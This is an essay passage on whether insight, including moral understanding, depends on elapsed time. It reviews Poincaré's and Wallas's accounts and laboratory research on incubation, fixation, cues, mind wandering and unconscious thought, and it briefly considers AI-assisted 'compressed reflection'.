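# Does moral insight need time? Incubation, sleep and the limits of compressed reflection

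## What does it mean to say that insight takes time?

People stuck on a problem often set it aside and find that they can solve it after a walk, a night's sleep or a month spent on other things. Psychologists call this interval an *incubation period*, and for about a century they have argued over whether it helps and, if so, why. Everyday advice applies the same idea to moral questions, as when people say "sleep on it", "give it a few weeks" or "you will see it differently when you are older". The advice may be sound, but it doesn't settle whether the passage of time itself helps or whether people just need time to do the thinking that helps.

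### Poincaré and Wallas

The best-known description of the experience is in *L'Invention Mathématique*, where the mathematician Henri Poincaré recalled the work behind his first memoir on Fuchsian functions (functions that repeat under a certain family of transformations, somewhat as the sine repeats with every full turn). For fifteen days he tried to prove that no such functions could exist, sitting at his table for an hour or two each day and trying many combinations without success. Then one evening he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and felt ideas collide until pairs of them locked together. By morning he had established that a class of these functions did exist. Soon afterwards he left Caen on a geological excursion, and the travelling made him forget his mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus at Coutances, he realized that the transformations he had been using were identical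 with those of non-Euclidean geometry. He carried on with a conversation, certain of the result, and checked it when he got home. He had another idea while on a seaside bluff, where he had gone in disgust after failing to solve some questions in arithmetic, and the answer to a last difficulty came to him as he walked along a street during his military service.

Poincaré took the suddenness of these ideas as a sign of long unconscious work. He compared ideas to the hooked atoms of Epicurus. They hang on a wall until conscious effort unhooks some of them and sets them moving, and they keep colliding after the thinker has turned to something else. Most of the resulting combinations are worthless and never reach awareness. He thought the ones that do are those that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty. In his view, days of apparently fruitless conscious effort must come first to set the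 ideas moving, and more conscious work must follow, because unconscious work provides only a starting point for a long calculation, never its result.

The English social psychologist Graham Wallas turned this into a general scheme in his book *The Art of Thought* (1926). He also drew on the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. *Current Understanding of the “Insight” Phenomenon Across Disciplines* recounts that Helmholtz told guests at his seventieth birthday banquet in 1891 that his best ideas came after he had studied a problem in detail, let it rest and looked for some pleasant distraction. Wallas distinguished four stages, which The Marginalian's *The Art of Thought* (2013) quotes at length. In *preparation*, the thinker investigates the problem from every side. In *incubation*, she does not consciously think about it. In *illumination*, the idea arrives, which no effort of will can bring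 about directly. In *verification*, she tests the idea and gives it an exact form.

Wallas thought incubation could be short, and he often preferred to spend it on other problems because that saved time. He recommended starting several pieces of work in succession and leaving each unfinished. He thought the trains of association that fail before one succeeds might last anywhere from a few seconds to several hours. His stages therefore give the order of events but not how many days or weeks a problem needs.

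Such accounts are weak evidence that time helps, partly because they are old memories. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, points out that Poincaré was describing episodes from nearly thirty years earlier, although he was still an active mathematician and could presumably have reported more recent ones. Gilhooly also says that several other famous stories are false: that Coleridge composed *Kubla Khan* in a dream, that finished works came into Mozart's head without error, and that Kekulé discovered the benzene ring in a dream.

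The accounts are also selected, because people rarely write about the walks on which nothing occurred to them. Poincaré could cite a journal's survey of mathematicians' working habits in which most, but not all, of the replies agreed with him. But his colleagues were presumably as likely as he was to remember the striking occasions and forget the rest.

Worst of all, they offer no comparison. If Poincaré had stayed in Caen and kept working, he might have made the connection with non-Euclidean geometry sooner, later or never. One of his own breakthroughs came without a break, on a night when coffee kept him awake. He also raised the possibility that rest simply restores the mind's force and freshness. He thought unconscious work was the more probable explanation, but his recollections gave him no way to decide between the two.

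### Insight, impasse and sleep

Here, *insight* means a sudden grasp of a solution or rule, usually after a change in how the person sees the problem. Psychologists have not agreed on a single definition, as *Deconstructing Insight* acknowledges. *Insight Is Not in the Problem* notes that some definitions refer to a mental process, others to a type of task and others to a feeling. That "Aha!" feeling tends to accompany correct answers in several kinds of laboratory puzzle, but it also accompanies some wrong ones. Poincaré found that his sense of certainty sometimes deceived him, especially about ideas that came to him in bed when he was half asleep.

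A puzzle in *Tulving’s (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited* illustrates the usual course of events. A gardener must plant four trees so that each stands at the same distance from every other. This is impossible on flat ground, because once three trees form an equilateral triangle, there is nowhere to put the fourth. Someone who keeps drawing plans on paper will reach an *impasse*, being stuck with no idea how to go on. She gets out through *restructuring*, a change in how she represents the parts of the problem and relates them to one another. Once she thinks in three dimensions, she can put the fourth tree on a mound in the middle of the triangle.

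According to the representational change theory, which *Intuition and Insight* describes, people get stuck on such a simple problem because of prior knowledge. Past experience leads solvers to impose constraints on the problem, and restructuring means lifting those constraints. The theory treats impasse as a precondition of insight, but this is disputed. *The irreconcilability of insight* reports recent work in which the full experience of being stuck preceded insight less often than psychologists had assumed. When an impasse does occur, it can last a moment or many years.

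Problems of this sort differ from analytical ones, which *Does Physical Interaction with Insight Problems Really Affect the Solution Rate?* likens to a labyrinth in which the solver explores, backs out of dead ends and tries another passage. More time in a labyrinth generally brings the solver closer to the exit, but someone who keeps drawing flat gardens gets no closer to placing the fourth tree. This is why we might suspect that a break could help where extra work would not.

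Moral questions fit this picture only in part. A father may suddenly see that what he had called firmness towards his son was spite, which looks very much like restructuring. But he can't confirm his new view of himself as simply as the gardener can measure the distances between her trees, and the force with which it strikes him is no proof. Wallas saw a related difficulty. In a passage that The Marginalian quotes, he remarked that a man who tries to see clearly his emotional relation to his country or his party is not quite solving a problem, although one can generally still tell the four stages apart in his thinking. Sudden insight is also not enough in ethics, because what matters is *moral understanding*, which means grasping why something is right or wrong well enough to explain it and to judge new cases.

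"Sleeping on it" can involve several stages of sleep. Researchers distinguish *N1*, the onset of sleep; *N2*, light sleep; *N3*, deep sleep; and *REM sleep*, the rapid-eye-movement stage in which dreams are most vivid. A sleeper ordinarily passes through these stages several times a night, while a short nap may include only the first one or two. Poincaré's deceptive ideas, which came at the edge of sleep, belong to N1 or its borders. Sleep also plays a part in *consolidation*, the process by which new memories become stable and connect with older knowledge. Anyone who claims that sleep brings insight therefore has to specify which stage is responsible and what it does that an equal period awake would not.

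### Steps, hours and days

A person who says an idea "took two weeks" may be talking about any of three quantities. *Reasoning steps* are the separate steps in the person's thinking, such as recalling a fact, drawing an inference, comparing two cases or giving up an assumption. *Working time* is the time the person spends consciously thinking about the question. *Elapsed time* is the calendar time from when the person starts thinking about the question to when they finish, including time spent on other things.

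Poincaré's first attempt on the Fuchsian functions took fifteen days of elapsed time and between fifteen and thirty hours of working time. The number of steps is unknown. During his military service, the elapsed time kept growing while the working time, if his memory was right, barely increased. According to *Creative Sparks or Paralysis Traps?*, incubation can last from a few minutes to many years, with the thinker's attention elsewhere throughout.

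Insight almost certainly takes steps and working time, since every conscious step takes some time. The contested claim is that it also depends on elapsed time. If it does, two people can go through the same steps in the same number of working hours and reach different conclusions because one spread the work over a fortnight and the other did it in an afternoon.

### Four ways in which elapsed time could matter

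Suppose a woman has been arguing with herself over whether to move her father into a care home against his wishes. One Sunday she gives up trying to decide. When she returns to the question a week later, it looks quite different to her. Several things could have happened in between.

Something may have happened in her mind while she attended to other matters. Poincaré explained his own case this way, and Gilhooly calls the process *unconscious work*. Gilhooly doubts that it could resemble ordinary reasoning, since a long chain of steps seems to require holding intermediate results in awareness. He suggests that activation spreads automatically from one idea to associated ideas until some combination becomes strong enough to notice. Consolidation during sleep would be another process that needs no attention from her.

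Or a bad idea may have faded. All that Sunday she kept returning to the sentence "he will never forgive me", and it blocked every other line of thought. Psychologists call this *fixation*, in which a wrong idea holds a person back because it keeps coming to mind. By the next weekend the sentence had faded, and she could consider other ideas. On this account, the week helped because it weakened the fixation, not because her mind produced anything new.

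The week also gave her opportunities to come across a cue or do more thinking. She may have overheard a neighbour describing how a trial stay had worked out, or thought the matter over on the drive to work. In that case, the days mattered only because they allowed these things to happen. A well-informed friend could have given her the same cue in five minutes on the first Sunday.

Finally, she may have had new experiences. Suppose her father fell in the kitchen and she sat up with him in hospital for two nights, where she learned what his fear was like and how much of the nursing she could bear. It is far from obvious that anyone could have conveyed this experience to her in words, as they could a cue.

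More than one of these may be at work in the same week, but they differ in what would be lost if the week were cut to an afternoon. Cues and extra thinking are the easiest to fit into a shorter period. Unconscious work and forgetting run at the brain's own pace, and concentrating harder doesn't speed them up. Experience of life depends on events, most of which can't be hurried.

### A strict test

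To find out whether elapsed time contributes anything of its own, an investigator has to vary only the elapsed time, keeping the reasoning steps and working time the same.

Laboratory studies of incubation approximate this. In the standard design, which Gilhooly describes, one group works on a problem, switches to a different task and then returns to the problem. A control group works on the problem for the same total time without a break. If the group with the break solves more, the difference is the *incubation effect*, which is modest on average. Experimenters cannot see or script people's reasoning steps, so they equalise what produces those steps by giving both groups the same problem, instructions, hints and working time.

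An experiment can easily fail the test without anyone noticing. Suppose one group works on a puzzle for thirty minutes on Monday, while a second group works on it for fifteen minutes on Monday and fifteen on Tuesday. The second group does better, and the experimenter credits the night in between. But people in the second group also spent an average of twenty minutes thinking about the puzzle on the bus home, which brought their working time to fifty minutes. The extra twenty minutes may account for all of their advantage.

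One remedy is to fill the break with a demanding task and compare people's performance on it with that of others who do only that task. People who are secretly working on the puzzle should do worse. Gilhooly regards this as a basic precaution and found that researchers had apparently not taken it until quite recently. It suits short breaks, because an experimenter can keep people occupied for ten minutes but not for three weeks, in which they will talk to their friends, read the news and think about whatever they like. The test is therefore hardest to apply over months and years, the intervals people usually have in mind when they say that moral wisdom takes time.

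Fatigue is a further complication, because people do less in a tired hour than in a fresh one, and a control group that works straight through may do worse for that reason alone. Comparing a short break with a long one helps. If ten minutes and a whole day do equally well, rest may be the entire explanation. Even a clean result leaves the cause uncertain. Ritter and Dijksterhuis (2014), in *Creativity*, write that most findings on incubation do not show whether unconscious processes produce the benefit. Under this test, a gain that comes from cues, further thinking or new experience does not count as an effect of elapsed time, though people might still find it hard to obtain without time passing.

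This matters for *compressed reflection*, in which AI would do many years' worth of reasoning in a short calendar time while people take part. AI can multiply the reasoning steps, and the participants can free up more working hours, but a six-week process would still not give them a year's worth of sleep or life experience. How much they would lose depends on how much of moral understanding comes from elapsed time rather than from reasoning steps and working hours.

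## Does setting a problem aside help people solve it?

In *The Penny Drops*, a survey of cryptic crossword solvers with nearly 800 responses on this point, 94.6% said that putting a puzzle aside when they are stuck helps at least sometimes, and 80.3% agreed that the answer is often obvious when they return. Neither the survey nor Poincaré's recollections compare taking a break with working without interruption. Laboratory experiments make that comparison, and on average they show that breaks help, but less than the solvers' confidence would suggest.

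### The experiment and its puzzles

In the standard experiment, one group takes a break from a problem, and a control group spends the same total time working on it without a break. Researchers call the work before the break the *preparation period*. For example, the first group might work for ten minutes, do anagrams for five and work for ten more, while the control group works for twenty minutes straight. The first group then has five more minutes between starting and finishing. The experimenter compares how many people in each group solved the problem, or how many ideas they produced.

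In a newer version, which Gilhooly calls immediate incubation, the break comes right after the instructions, before the participant has consciously worked on the problem.

Researchers mostly use three kinds of problem, including *remote associates* and *divergent thinking* tasks. In remote associates problems, which are linguistic, the participant sees three words, such as "cottage", "blue" and "mouse", and has to find a fourth that goes with all of them ("cheese"). Divergent thinking tasks have no single right answer. The participant might list unusual uses for a brick, and the experimenter scores the list for the number and originality of its ideas. In *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation*, Du, Gordon and Tolmie (2025) counted a use as original if fewer than a fifth of their participants suggested it.

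Visual insight puzzles make up the third kind. Henok, Vallée-Tourangeau and Vallée-Tourangeau (2018) used one called the cheap necklace problem in *Incubation and interactivity in insight problem solving*. The participant has four chains of three links each and must join them into one closed necklace for no more than 15 cents. Opening a link costs 2 cents and closing one costs 3. Nearly everyone starts by joining the chains end to end, which looks like good progress because a single join makes half the necklace for 5 cents. But completing the necklace this way takes four joins and costs 20 cents. The solution is to open all three links of one chain, for 6 cents, and use them to connect the other three chains, for 9. Fewer than one person in ten usually finds it with pen and paper.

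Henok and colleagues describe an experiment with this puzzle in which the psychologist Silveira interrupted people thirteen minutes after they had reached an impasse and gave them a short questionnaire. Of those who went straight back to work, 38% solved the puzzle, compared with 81% of those who took a four-hour break first.

### How large the effect is

Some experiments, unlike Silveira's, show no benefit from a break. In *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, Sio and Ormerod (2009) carried out a meta-analysis, statistically pooling the results of 117 studies that together covered all three kinds of problem. The average *effect size d*, as Gilhooly reports it, was 0.29, which means that scores were on average 0.29 standard deviations higher with a break than without one. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread.

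To convert that effect into a number of people, we have to assume that performance on a given puzzle follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve and that everyone above a certain threshold solves it. If 40% solve it without a break, the threshold is 0.25 standard deviations above the average. A break that moves the whole curve up by 0.29 standard deviations puts the threshold 0.04 below the new average, so about 51% solve it. In a group of a hundred, about eleven people would succeed who would otherwise have failed. On a very hard puzzle, the solution rate would rise from 10% to about 16%, a smaller absolute gain. On the same model, Silveira's result corresponds to a d of about 1.2, four times the average effect.

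Sio and Ormerod also looked for *moderators*, features of an experiment that go with a larger or smaller effect, and found that the kind of problem was one. Divergent thinking tasks benefited more from a break than linguistic or visual insight puzzles did. This makes it a little harder to learn about judgement from these experiments, because the biggest gains come on tasks where success largely means having more ideas. Someone deciding whether to move her father into a care home might think of more options after a break, but she would still have to judge which was right.

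The effect was larger when people prepared for longer, and Henok and colleagues identify preparation time as the main moderator for visual puzzles. This fits Poincaré's view that conscious struggle has to come first. But fatigue in the control group could also explain it, since longer preparation means that group works longer without a break.

Demanding tasks during the break reduced the benefit. On linguistic puzzles, an easy task produced a larger effect than rest, which surprised Sio and Ormerod. They also examined cues, meaning hints or misleading suggestions that participants came across during the experiment.

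All of these comparisons need some caution because most are between different experiments. A laboratory that gives participants a long preparation period may also choose harder puzzles or recruit different people, and a meta-analysis can only partly separate the effects of these differences.

### Whether the estimate has held

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, pooled 195 effect sizes from 52 studies and found a somewhat higher average, a d of 0.393. Their 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, ran from 0.253 to 0.533. In the example above, an effect in that range would raise a 40% solution rate to between 50% and 61%. The older figure of 0.29 falls inside the interval, so the two analyses agree fairly well about the average. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the later analysis presumably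 includes many of the experiments in the earlier one.

The two analyses agree less about what moderates the effect. Sio and Ormerod found that the mental demand of the task done during the break made a difference, whereas Liu and colleagues found that it did not. Liu and colleagues did find that misleading cues had a different effect from helpful or irrelevant ones, but their abstract describes this effect as both "stronger and more negative", which leaves its direction unclear.

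A more serious worry is *publication bias*. If experiments that find an effect are published more easily than those that don't, the average of the published results will be too high. Neither meta-analysis reports a correction for this in its abstract. A correction could matter, because it made a large difference in research on creativity training. Sio also co-wrote *The impact of creativity training on creative performance* (2024), a meta-analysis of 169 studies of programmes that try to make people more creative. It criticises earlier reviews for overlooking publication bias, and its own average effect fell from 0.53 to between 0.29 and 0.32 after adjustment. Incubation studies may not be inflated to the same degree. If they were, Sio and Ormerod's 0.29 would shrink to about 0.17, and a break would raise a 40% solution rate to roughly 47%.

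Small samples make the problem worse. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment with twenty people in each group would detect a true effect of 0.29 only about one time in seven. A four-in-five chance of detecting it would require nearly 190 people in each group. Small experiments will therefore often miss the effect even if it is real, and the few that detect it will tend to exaggerate its size.

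Later studies have failed to reproduce the result of a well-known experiment. Baird, Smallwood and colleagues (2012), in *Inspired by Distraction Mind Wandering Facilitates Creative Incubation*, asked people to think of unusual uses for objects and then gave them a demanding task, an easy task, a rest or no break. Only the people given the easy task improved. In that task, called "0-back", a person watches a series of items and reports each one that matches a fixed target, which leaves plenty of room for the mind to wander. FORRT's *Inspired by Distraction*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the finding. Murray and colleagues tested 443 people across two studies and found no evidence that mind wandering during a break helps with divergent thinking. According to Du and colleagues, Steindorf and colleagues also used the 0-back task and found no advantage,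 and Smeekens and Kane found no link between mind wandering and later performance with any of several break tasks.

These failures are mainly evidence against the idea that a good break is an easy task that lets the mind drift, and weaker evidence against the general claim that breaks help. In an experiment that did include a control group without a break, Teng and Lien (2022), in *Propensity or diversity?*, found no benefit from the 0-back task, but people who did a focused-breathing exercise during the break did better than those who did the 0-back task. This pattern supports the view of Brosowsky, Gross and colleagues, in *Jumping About*, that the literature as a whole shows a benefit that depends on the context. It could also arise if the true effect were small and results varied considerably by chance from one experiment to the next.

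Researchers have begun to *preregister* their studies, which means publishing the hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data, so that they can't choose the most flattering analysis afterwards. In the preregistered study *Mind wandering during creative incubation predicts increases in creative performance*, participants wrote two short stories with a ten-minute break between them, and a control group wrote theirs without a break. People whose minds wandered more during the break tended to improve more. This doesn't show that mind wandering caused the improvement, because people whose minds wander more may differ in other ways from people who concentrate. It also doesn't show that the break helped, because the finding would hold even if everyone with a break had done no better than the control group.

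Some studies have no control group. Du and colleagues gave all 85 participants a fifteen-minute break and found that they listed more uses afterwards, especially for objects they had already worked on. But the participants also worked on those objects a second time, and the additional working time alone could have produced the extra ideas.

### Whether a longer break helps more

If elapsed time itself helped people solve problems, we might expect longer breaks to help more. Sio and Ormerod examined break length as a moderator in what was then the largest analysis of the subject. In their abstract, they report a larger effect with longer preparation, but they don't report one with longer breaks. Break length may still matter, but the findings in the abstract don't support the idea that more time away is better.

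Single experiments that vary the length of the break are more informative, because they can hold the puzzle and the participants constant. In a study by Segal that Gilhooly describes, people tried to find the combined area of a square and a parallelogram that overlaps it. They worked until they felt stuck, took a break of four or twelve minutes, and then had up to six more minutes to finish. Both breaks helped, but the longer one helped no more than the shorter.

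Research on decisions suggests the same, if anything more strongly. Gilhooly also reports a meta-analysis of 92 studies in which people read about a decision and then took a break before thinking about it consciously. The average benefit was 0.224 on a scale similar to d, and was larger with shorter breaks. Du and colleagues chose a fifteen-minute break partly because earlier reviews suggested that breaks can be too long.

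Results conflict for breaks of several hours. In Silveira's study, a four-hour break more than doubled the solution rate on the necklace puzzle. *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks* found no significant gain from a four-hour break, but it had only nineteen or twenty people in each group.

Experiments with breaks of weeks are very rare. Henok and colleagues ran one with the necklace puzzle to come closer to the stories that scientists and artists tell. They gave 63 psychology students up to thirty minutes on the puzzle, asked them not to work on it or discuss it for two weeks, and then gave them up to thirty minutes more. Some students worked from a picture with pen and paper, and others had metal chains that they could open and close. Of the students who had failed the first time, 5 of 33 using paper and 7 of 16 using chains solved the puzzle in the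 second session.

The experiment had no group that carried on working without a break, so it can't show whether the fortnight away helped. Most of the students who failed at the first session had given up early. Only seven of the 33 in the paper group used their full half hour, and the rest stopped after about nine minutes on average. The second session therefore gave them working time they had chosen not to use before, and some might have found the answer in the first session if they had kept going.

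A second experiment makes the two-week break look even less important. Henok and colleagues had another 61 students swap materials between the two sessions. Of the students who failed on paper and came back to the chains, 14 of 23 succeeded, compared with only 1 of 20 who failed with the chains and came back to paper. Both groups had been away for the same two weeks, so something else must explain the difference. Henok and colleagues attribute it to what the students could do with the puzzle when they returned.

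### From minutes to months

Laboratory breaks usually last a few minutes, as Henok and colleagues note, whereas the breaks in famous stories last weeks or months. Six months is about 17,500 times as long as fifteen minutes, so the effect of a short break doesn't establish that a much longer one would have a larger effect, or that it would have none.

If a benefit appears after four minutes in the short experiments, then at least part of what people gain from putting a problem aside doesn't require a week. Someone who returns to a question after a month and sees the answer at once may owe that entirely to the first few minutes away from it.

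These experiments cannot show whether it did add something. A break of a few minutes includes no night's sleep, almost no new experience and little time to forget. If any of those helps, the benefit could be large over months yet undetectable over minutes. The puzzles also differ from most questions that people think about for months. A participant first sees the necklace problem that day, has no stake in the answer and knows that one exists. A woman who has argued with herself about her father for half a year has a stake in every option, and she may be waiting partly to find out what she can live with.

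## What could be happening during the break?

*Hatching a Theory of Incubation Effects* (Kaplan and Davidson, 1989) sorts explanations of why a break helps using two methodologists' terms for changes during an experiment that have nothing to do with the treatment. *History* is what happens to participants between the first measurement and the last. *Maturation* is how they change with time whatever happens to them, for example by tiring, forgetting or growing older. The distinction is useful because maturation takes time, whereas the events that make up history could in principle have happened sooner.

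### Thinking that people don't remember

The least mysterious explanation is that people keep thinking about the problem and forget that they did. J. E. Teeple, a scientist who answered a questionnaire on creative thinking in 1931, had revelations in his berth on a train while reading a detective story. Once he checked the time and realized he had been looking at the same page for almost three-quarters of an hour. Kaplan and Davidson sketch how this could happen. Working memory, which holds what a person has in mind at one moment, has room for only a few items. If thoughts replace one another quickly enough, none of the intermediate steps stays long enough to enter long-term memory, and the answer seems to come from nowhere.

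If a longer break helps only because it gives people more time to keep thinking about the problem, they should do worse on the task that fills the break. Gilhooly and his co-workers tested this in two studies. People who had to find unusual uses for an object spent a break solving anagrams or rotating shapes in their heads. They did these tasks no worse than people who had no other problem waiting, and in one study they rotated shapes better. The explanation also predicts that people who did worse on the filler task would do better on the problem afterwards, which would give a negative correlation between the two scores. The eight correlations averaged 0.11, which is slightly positive.

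Gilhooly concludes that we can safely rule out extra conscious thinking during the break as an explanation. He is probably right about short breaks full of demanding work, although people can think of a use for a brick in a second or two, and doing so a few times would barely lower their score on an anagram task. For a week-long break, extra conscious thinking is still the first explanation to suspect, whether or not people remember doing it.

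### Forgetting the wrong idea

In 1938 the psychologist Robert Woodworth proposed that a break helps because fixation fades, and Herbert Simon later developed the idea. The solver forgets the details of her failed approaches but keeps some of the useful facts she learned while trying them, so she starts again knowing more than she did the first time. On this view the break has to last until the fixation fades, which might take minutes for a word puzzle and much longer for a belief held for years.

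Smith and Blankenship tested this by giving people word puzzles with misleading cues. Seabrook and Dienes report in *Incubation in Problem Solving as a Context Effect* that a break helped as the cues became less disruptive. Smith later varied the length of the break and asked people to recall the cues when they came back. According to Gilhooly, people were more likely to solve a puzzle if they had forgotten its misleading cue, and more likely to have forgotten the cue after a longer break.

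This is the most direct evidence that longer waking breaks can help more, and it includes an explanation. However, Smith could control only how long the breaks were, not whether people forgot a cue, and those who forgot one may have paid less attention to it in the first place.

Segal's finding that four minutes away helped as much as twelve fits a weaker version of the idea, in which people only need to turn their attention elsewhere. Segal's and Smith's results could both be right if some wrong ideas fade faster than others. In Segal's puzzle the obstacle was a way of seeing two overlapping shapes, which may lapse as soon as someone looks away. Smith's participants had a misleading word in memory, which may take longer to fade. The sentence "he will never forgive me" is more like the misleading word, but a week away from the problem won't help a daughter who keeps the sentence fresh by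 repeating it to herself.

### Cues and changes of scene

According to legend, Archimedes had given up trying to measure the volume of an irregular crown when he got into his bath and noticed the water rise. Seifert and colleagues explain such cases by *opportunistic assimilation*. They suggest that people who reach an impasse store the problem in long-term memory as an open question, which helps them absorb relevant information they come across later.

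An old experiment by Norman Maier shows that a cue can help someone solve a problem without their noticing it. His participants had to tie together two hanging strings that were too far apart to hold at once. When Maier brushed against one string, apparently by accident, and set it swinging, more people thought of making a pendulum, but they did not connect the idea with what he had done.

If chance cues explain incubation, a longer break helps only because it gives people more chances to come across a useful cue. The right cue would then help as much a minute after the impasse as a month after, and might help more. In memory experiments, Yaniv, Meyer and Davidson found that seeing an answer helped people more if they had already met the question, but only if the answer came soon after their first attempt. People may not stay receptive to the answer to an unsolved problem for long.

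Attempts to show the same thing in problem solving have had mixed results. Dodds, Smith and Ward gave people a break from problems they had failed to solve, and during it showed them either the answers or words related to the answers. The clues helped only people who were told to use them, and only when the clues were the answers themselves. Kokinov and colleagues found nearly the reverse with a diagram. It helped most when it was part of another problem that participants weren't working on, and telling them to use it as a clue left them worse off than giving them no hint. Seabrook and Dienes speculate that a single idea can influence solvers without their noticing, but that a mixture of clues to several problems needs deliberate attention.

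Seabrook and Dienes think psychologists don't need the idea of a stored question. In their view, each setting brings its own associations to mind, so someone who tries a problem in two settings has two chances to find a helpful association. They tested this on sixty students with anagrams such as OKMNEY. Before one anagram session, the students spent seven minutes searching a grid of letters for animal names, and before the other they searched for fruit and vegetables. No word in the grids was the answer to an anagram. Different experimenters ran the word searches and the anagrams, and the students believed they were in two unrelated studies.

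Seabrook and Dienes gave students anagrams in two sessions, with a seven-minute break between them. Some anagrams appeared in both sessions, and others appeared only in the second, for a longer unbroken stretch. They compared the two sets over the same thirty seconds of total work. After a correction for practice, splitting the work raised the solution rate by about 13 percentage points for anagrams whose answers were animals, fruit or vegetables. Anagrams with unrelated answers showed no gain, although the break was the same length.

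That comparison comes close to the strict test of elapsed time, because the time away was the same for every anagram and the benefit appeared only where the change of setting was relevant. The estimates are rough, since each student saw only four unbroken anagrams of each kind. Solving an anagram also means thinking of a word rather than seeing the problem in a new way. Still, if Seabrook and Dienes are right, the length of the break doesn't matter, and someone could get the benefit by moving to another room and talking about something else for a few minutes.

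### Work below awareness

Poincaré preferred the explanation that the mind keeps working on the problem unconsciously. Gilhooly doubts that this work could resemble ordinary reasoning, but the psychologist Ran Hassin argues that unconscious processes can perform the same basic functions as conscious ones. Hassin cites experiments in which sums shown too briefly to notice affected people's later responses. Gilhooly replies that such sums activate related numbers in general, while a long calculation needs exactly the right number at every step.

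Gilhooly adds a goal to his own account of spreading activation. The goal stays active just below awareness when someone puts a problem aside. If activation reaches an idea that fits the goal, the goal and the idea strengthen each other until both become conscious. This would explain why answers arrive suddenly, without relying on the sense of beauty that Poincaré thought selected the good combinations. Gilhooly supposes that the goal can stay active for an extended period, which leaves unclear how long a break remains useful. More time should help while activation is still spreading and stop helping once it has died away.

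Immediate incubation offers the best test, because the break comes before people can fix on a wrong idea or grow tired of the task. Dijksterhuis and Meurs found that people gave more creative uses for a brick if they briefly did something else after hearing the instructions. But the researchers had not asked for unusual uses, so participants may simply have remembered rare ones. Gilhooly and his colleagues repeated the experiment but asked for unusual uses. People who had an immediate break did better than those who had one partway through, and both groups did better than people who had no break.

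A later experiment varied what people did during the break. Some participants had a verbal problem, finding uses for an object, and others had a spatial one, combining imagined shapes. Those with the verbal problem gained more from a break spent rotating shapes, and those with the spatial problem gained more from anagrams. We would expect this if unconscious work on a problem needs the same mental resources as conscious work of that kind. If breaks helped people by letting them forget wrong ideas, the pattern should be the opposite, because a similar task should interfere more with those ideas and weaken them faster.

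These are the strongest results for unconscious work, and they rule out forgetting as the only cause of incubation. They are less decisive against stolen conscious thinking, which could produce the same crossover because it is presumably easier to think of uses for a brick while rotating shapes than while unscrambling words. The experiments also used tasks that require many ideas, where breaks help most. Gilhooly writes that his account still needs work before it covers insight puzzles or the larger problems of real life.

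### Mind wandering

If ideas combine more freely when attention is less focused, a break that lets the mind drift should help more than one that occupies it. This was the reasoning behind Baird and colleagues' experiment, in which only an easy task improved people's lists of unusual uses. During the twelve-minute breaks, the harder task made people remember the digit they had just seen. Afterwards, all 145 students listed uses for the two objects they had started with and for two new ones.

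The easy task helped only with the objects that the students had already worked on, which suggests that it helped with the unfinished problem rather than making the students more creative in general. The students in the three groups with a break reported thinking about the uses equally often during it. Those who rested did no better than those who had no break, which counts against recovery from fatigue as the explanation. This result also casts some doubt on the conclusion about mind wandering, since people sitting quietly for twelve minutes have little to do but let their minds wander. The difference in mind wandering between the easy and harder tasks was also small, at 2.47 against 2.15 on a five-point scale that the students filled in from memory.

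*What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?*, by Murray, Liang and colleagues, is the largest attempt to reproduce this result. It found a much bigger difference in mind wandering than the original study did, but no difference in how creative people's ideas were. The researchers interrupted people during the break to ask what they had just been thinking about. In the study closest to the original, people with the easy task were thinking about something else at 44% of these checks, compared with 13% for people with a hard task. On a five-point creativity scale, the easy-task group's uses for the repeated object scored 2.48 and the hard-task group's scored 2.51.

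Murray and colleagues suggest that drifting thoughts are often plans and worries, which can be as fixated as thoughts about a problem someone is stuck on. They also conjecture, reasonably, that breakthroughs on matters of personal concern might need hours, days or weeks. *When the Muses Strike* (Gable, Hopper and Schooler, 2019) comes closer to such cases, using reports from working physicists and writers. Ideas that came during mind wandering were more likely than ideas at work to involve getting past an impasse and to feel like an "aha" moment. But people who reach an impasse tend to stop working, so their solutions would often come during mind wandering even if it contributed nothing.

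### Unconscious thought and complex choices

The boldest claim for the unconscious concerned decisions rather than puzzles. In experiments from 2004 and 2006, Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues gave people a long series of facts about several cars, flats or possible flatmates. Some participants then thought carefully about which to choose, while others did an unrelated task. In some of the experiments, the distracted people picked the best option more often. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren concluded in 2006 that unconscious thought can handle far more information than conscious thought, and that people facing a complex choice should therefore take in the facts and then turn to something else. *On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) later combined six experiments by supporters of the theory, in which 62% of people chose the best option after distraction and 31%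 after deliberation.

Early doubts came from Acker's (2008) *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, which failed to reproduce the advantage with 98 students and then pooled 17 experiments. Only five had found a significant advantage for distraction, and they had the largest effects and the smallest samples. In 2011 Strick, Dijksterhuis and colleagues responded with the meta-analysis of decision studies that Gilhooly cites, arguing that the effect is real but depends on conditions such as the complexity of the choice and the kind of distraction. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, ran four small experiments under the recommended conditions and found no significant advantage in any.

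For the large replication, Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested 399 students under the same conditions. Each student read twelve facts about each of four cars or flats, one every two and a half seconds. The best option had nine good features and the worst had three. The students made one choice after thinking about it and another after three minutes of word puzzles. They chose correctly 58.2% of the time after deliberation and 61.9% after distraction, a difference that chance could easily explain. The Bayes factor was nearly eight, meaning the data were nearly eight times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of the size that supporters had reported.

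Nieuwenstein and colleagues also pooled 61 results from comparable experiments. Twelve significantly favoured distraction, four significantly favoured deliberation, and 45 showed no significant difference. The average advantage for distraction was 0.15, but fell to 0.018 after a correction for missing unfavourable studies. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) pooled the evidence on medical decisions by experts and novices and found no significant benefit from distraction.

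Dijksterhuis and Strick defended the idea of unconscious thought again in 2016, citing evidence from a variety of decision tasks. But a large study that followed Strick's own recommendations found no advantage for distraction over deliberation. The distracted students did as well as those who deliberated, and a simpler explanation than unconscious thought is that most of them had made up their minds while reading. Students who could decide when to stop deliberating took 23 seconds on average and did about as well as those who had to spend three minutes. The experiment cannot show that either distraction or deliberation helped, because no group had to choose immediately.

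### Pupils during a break

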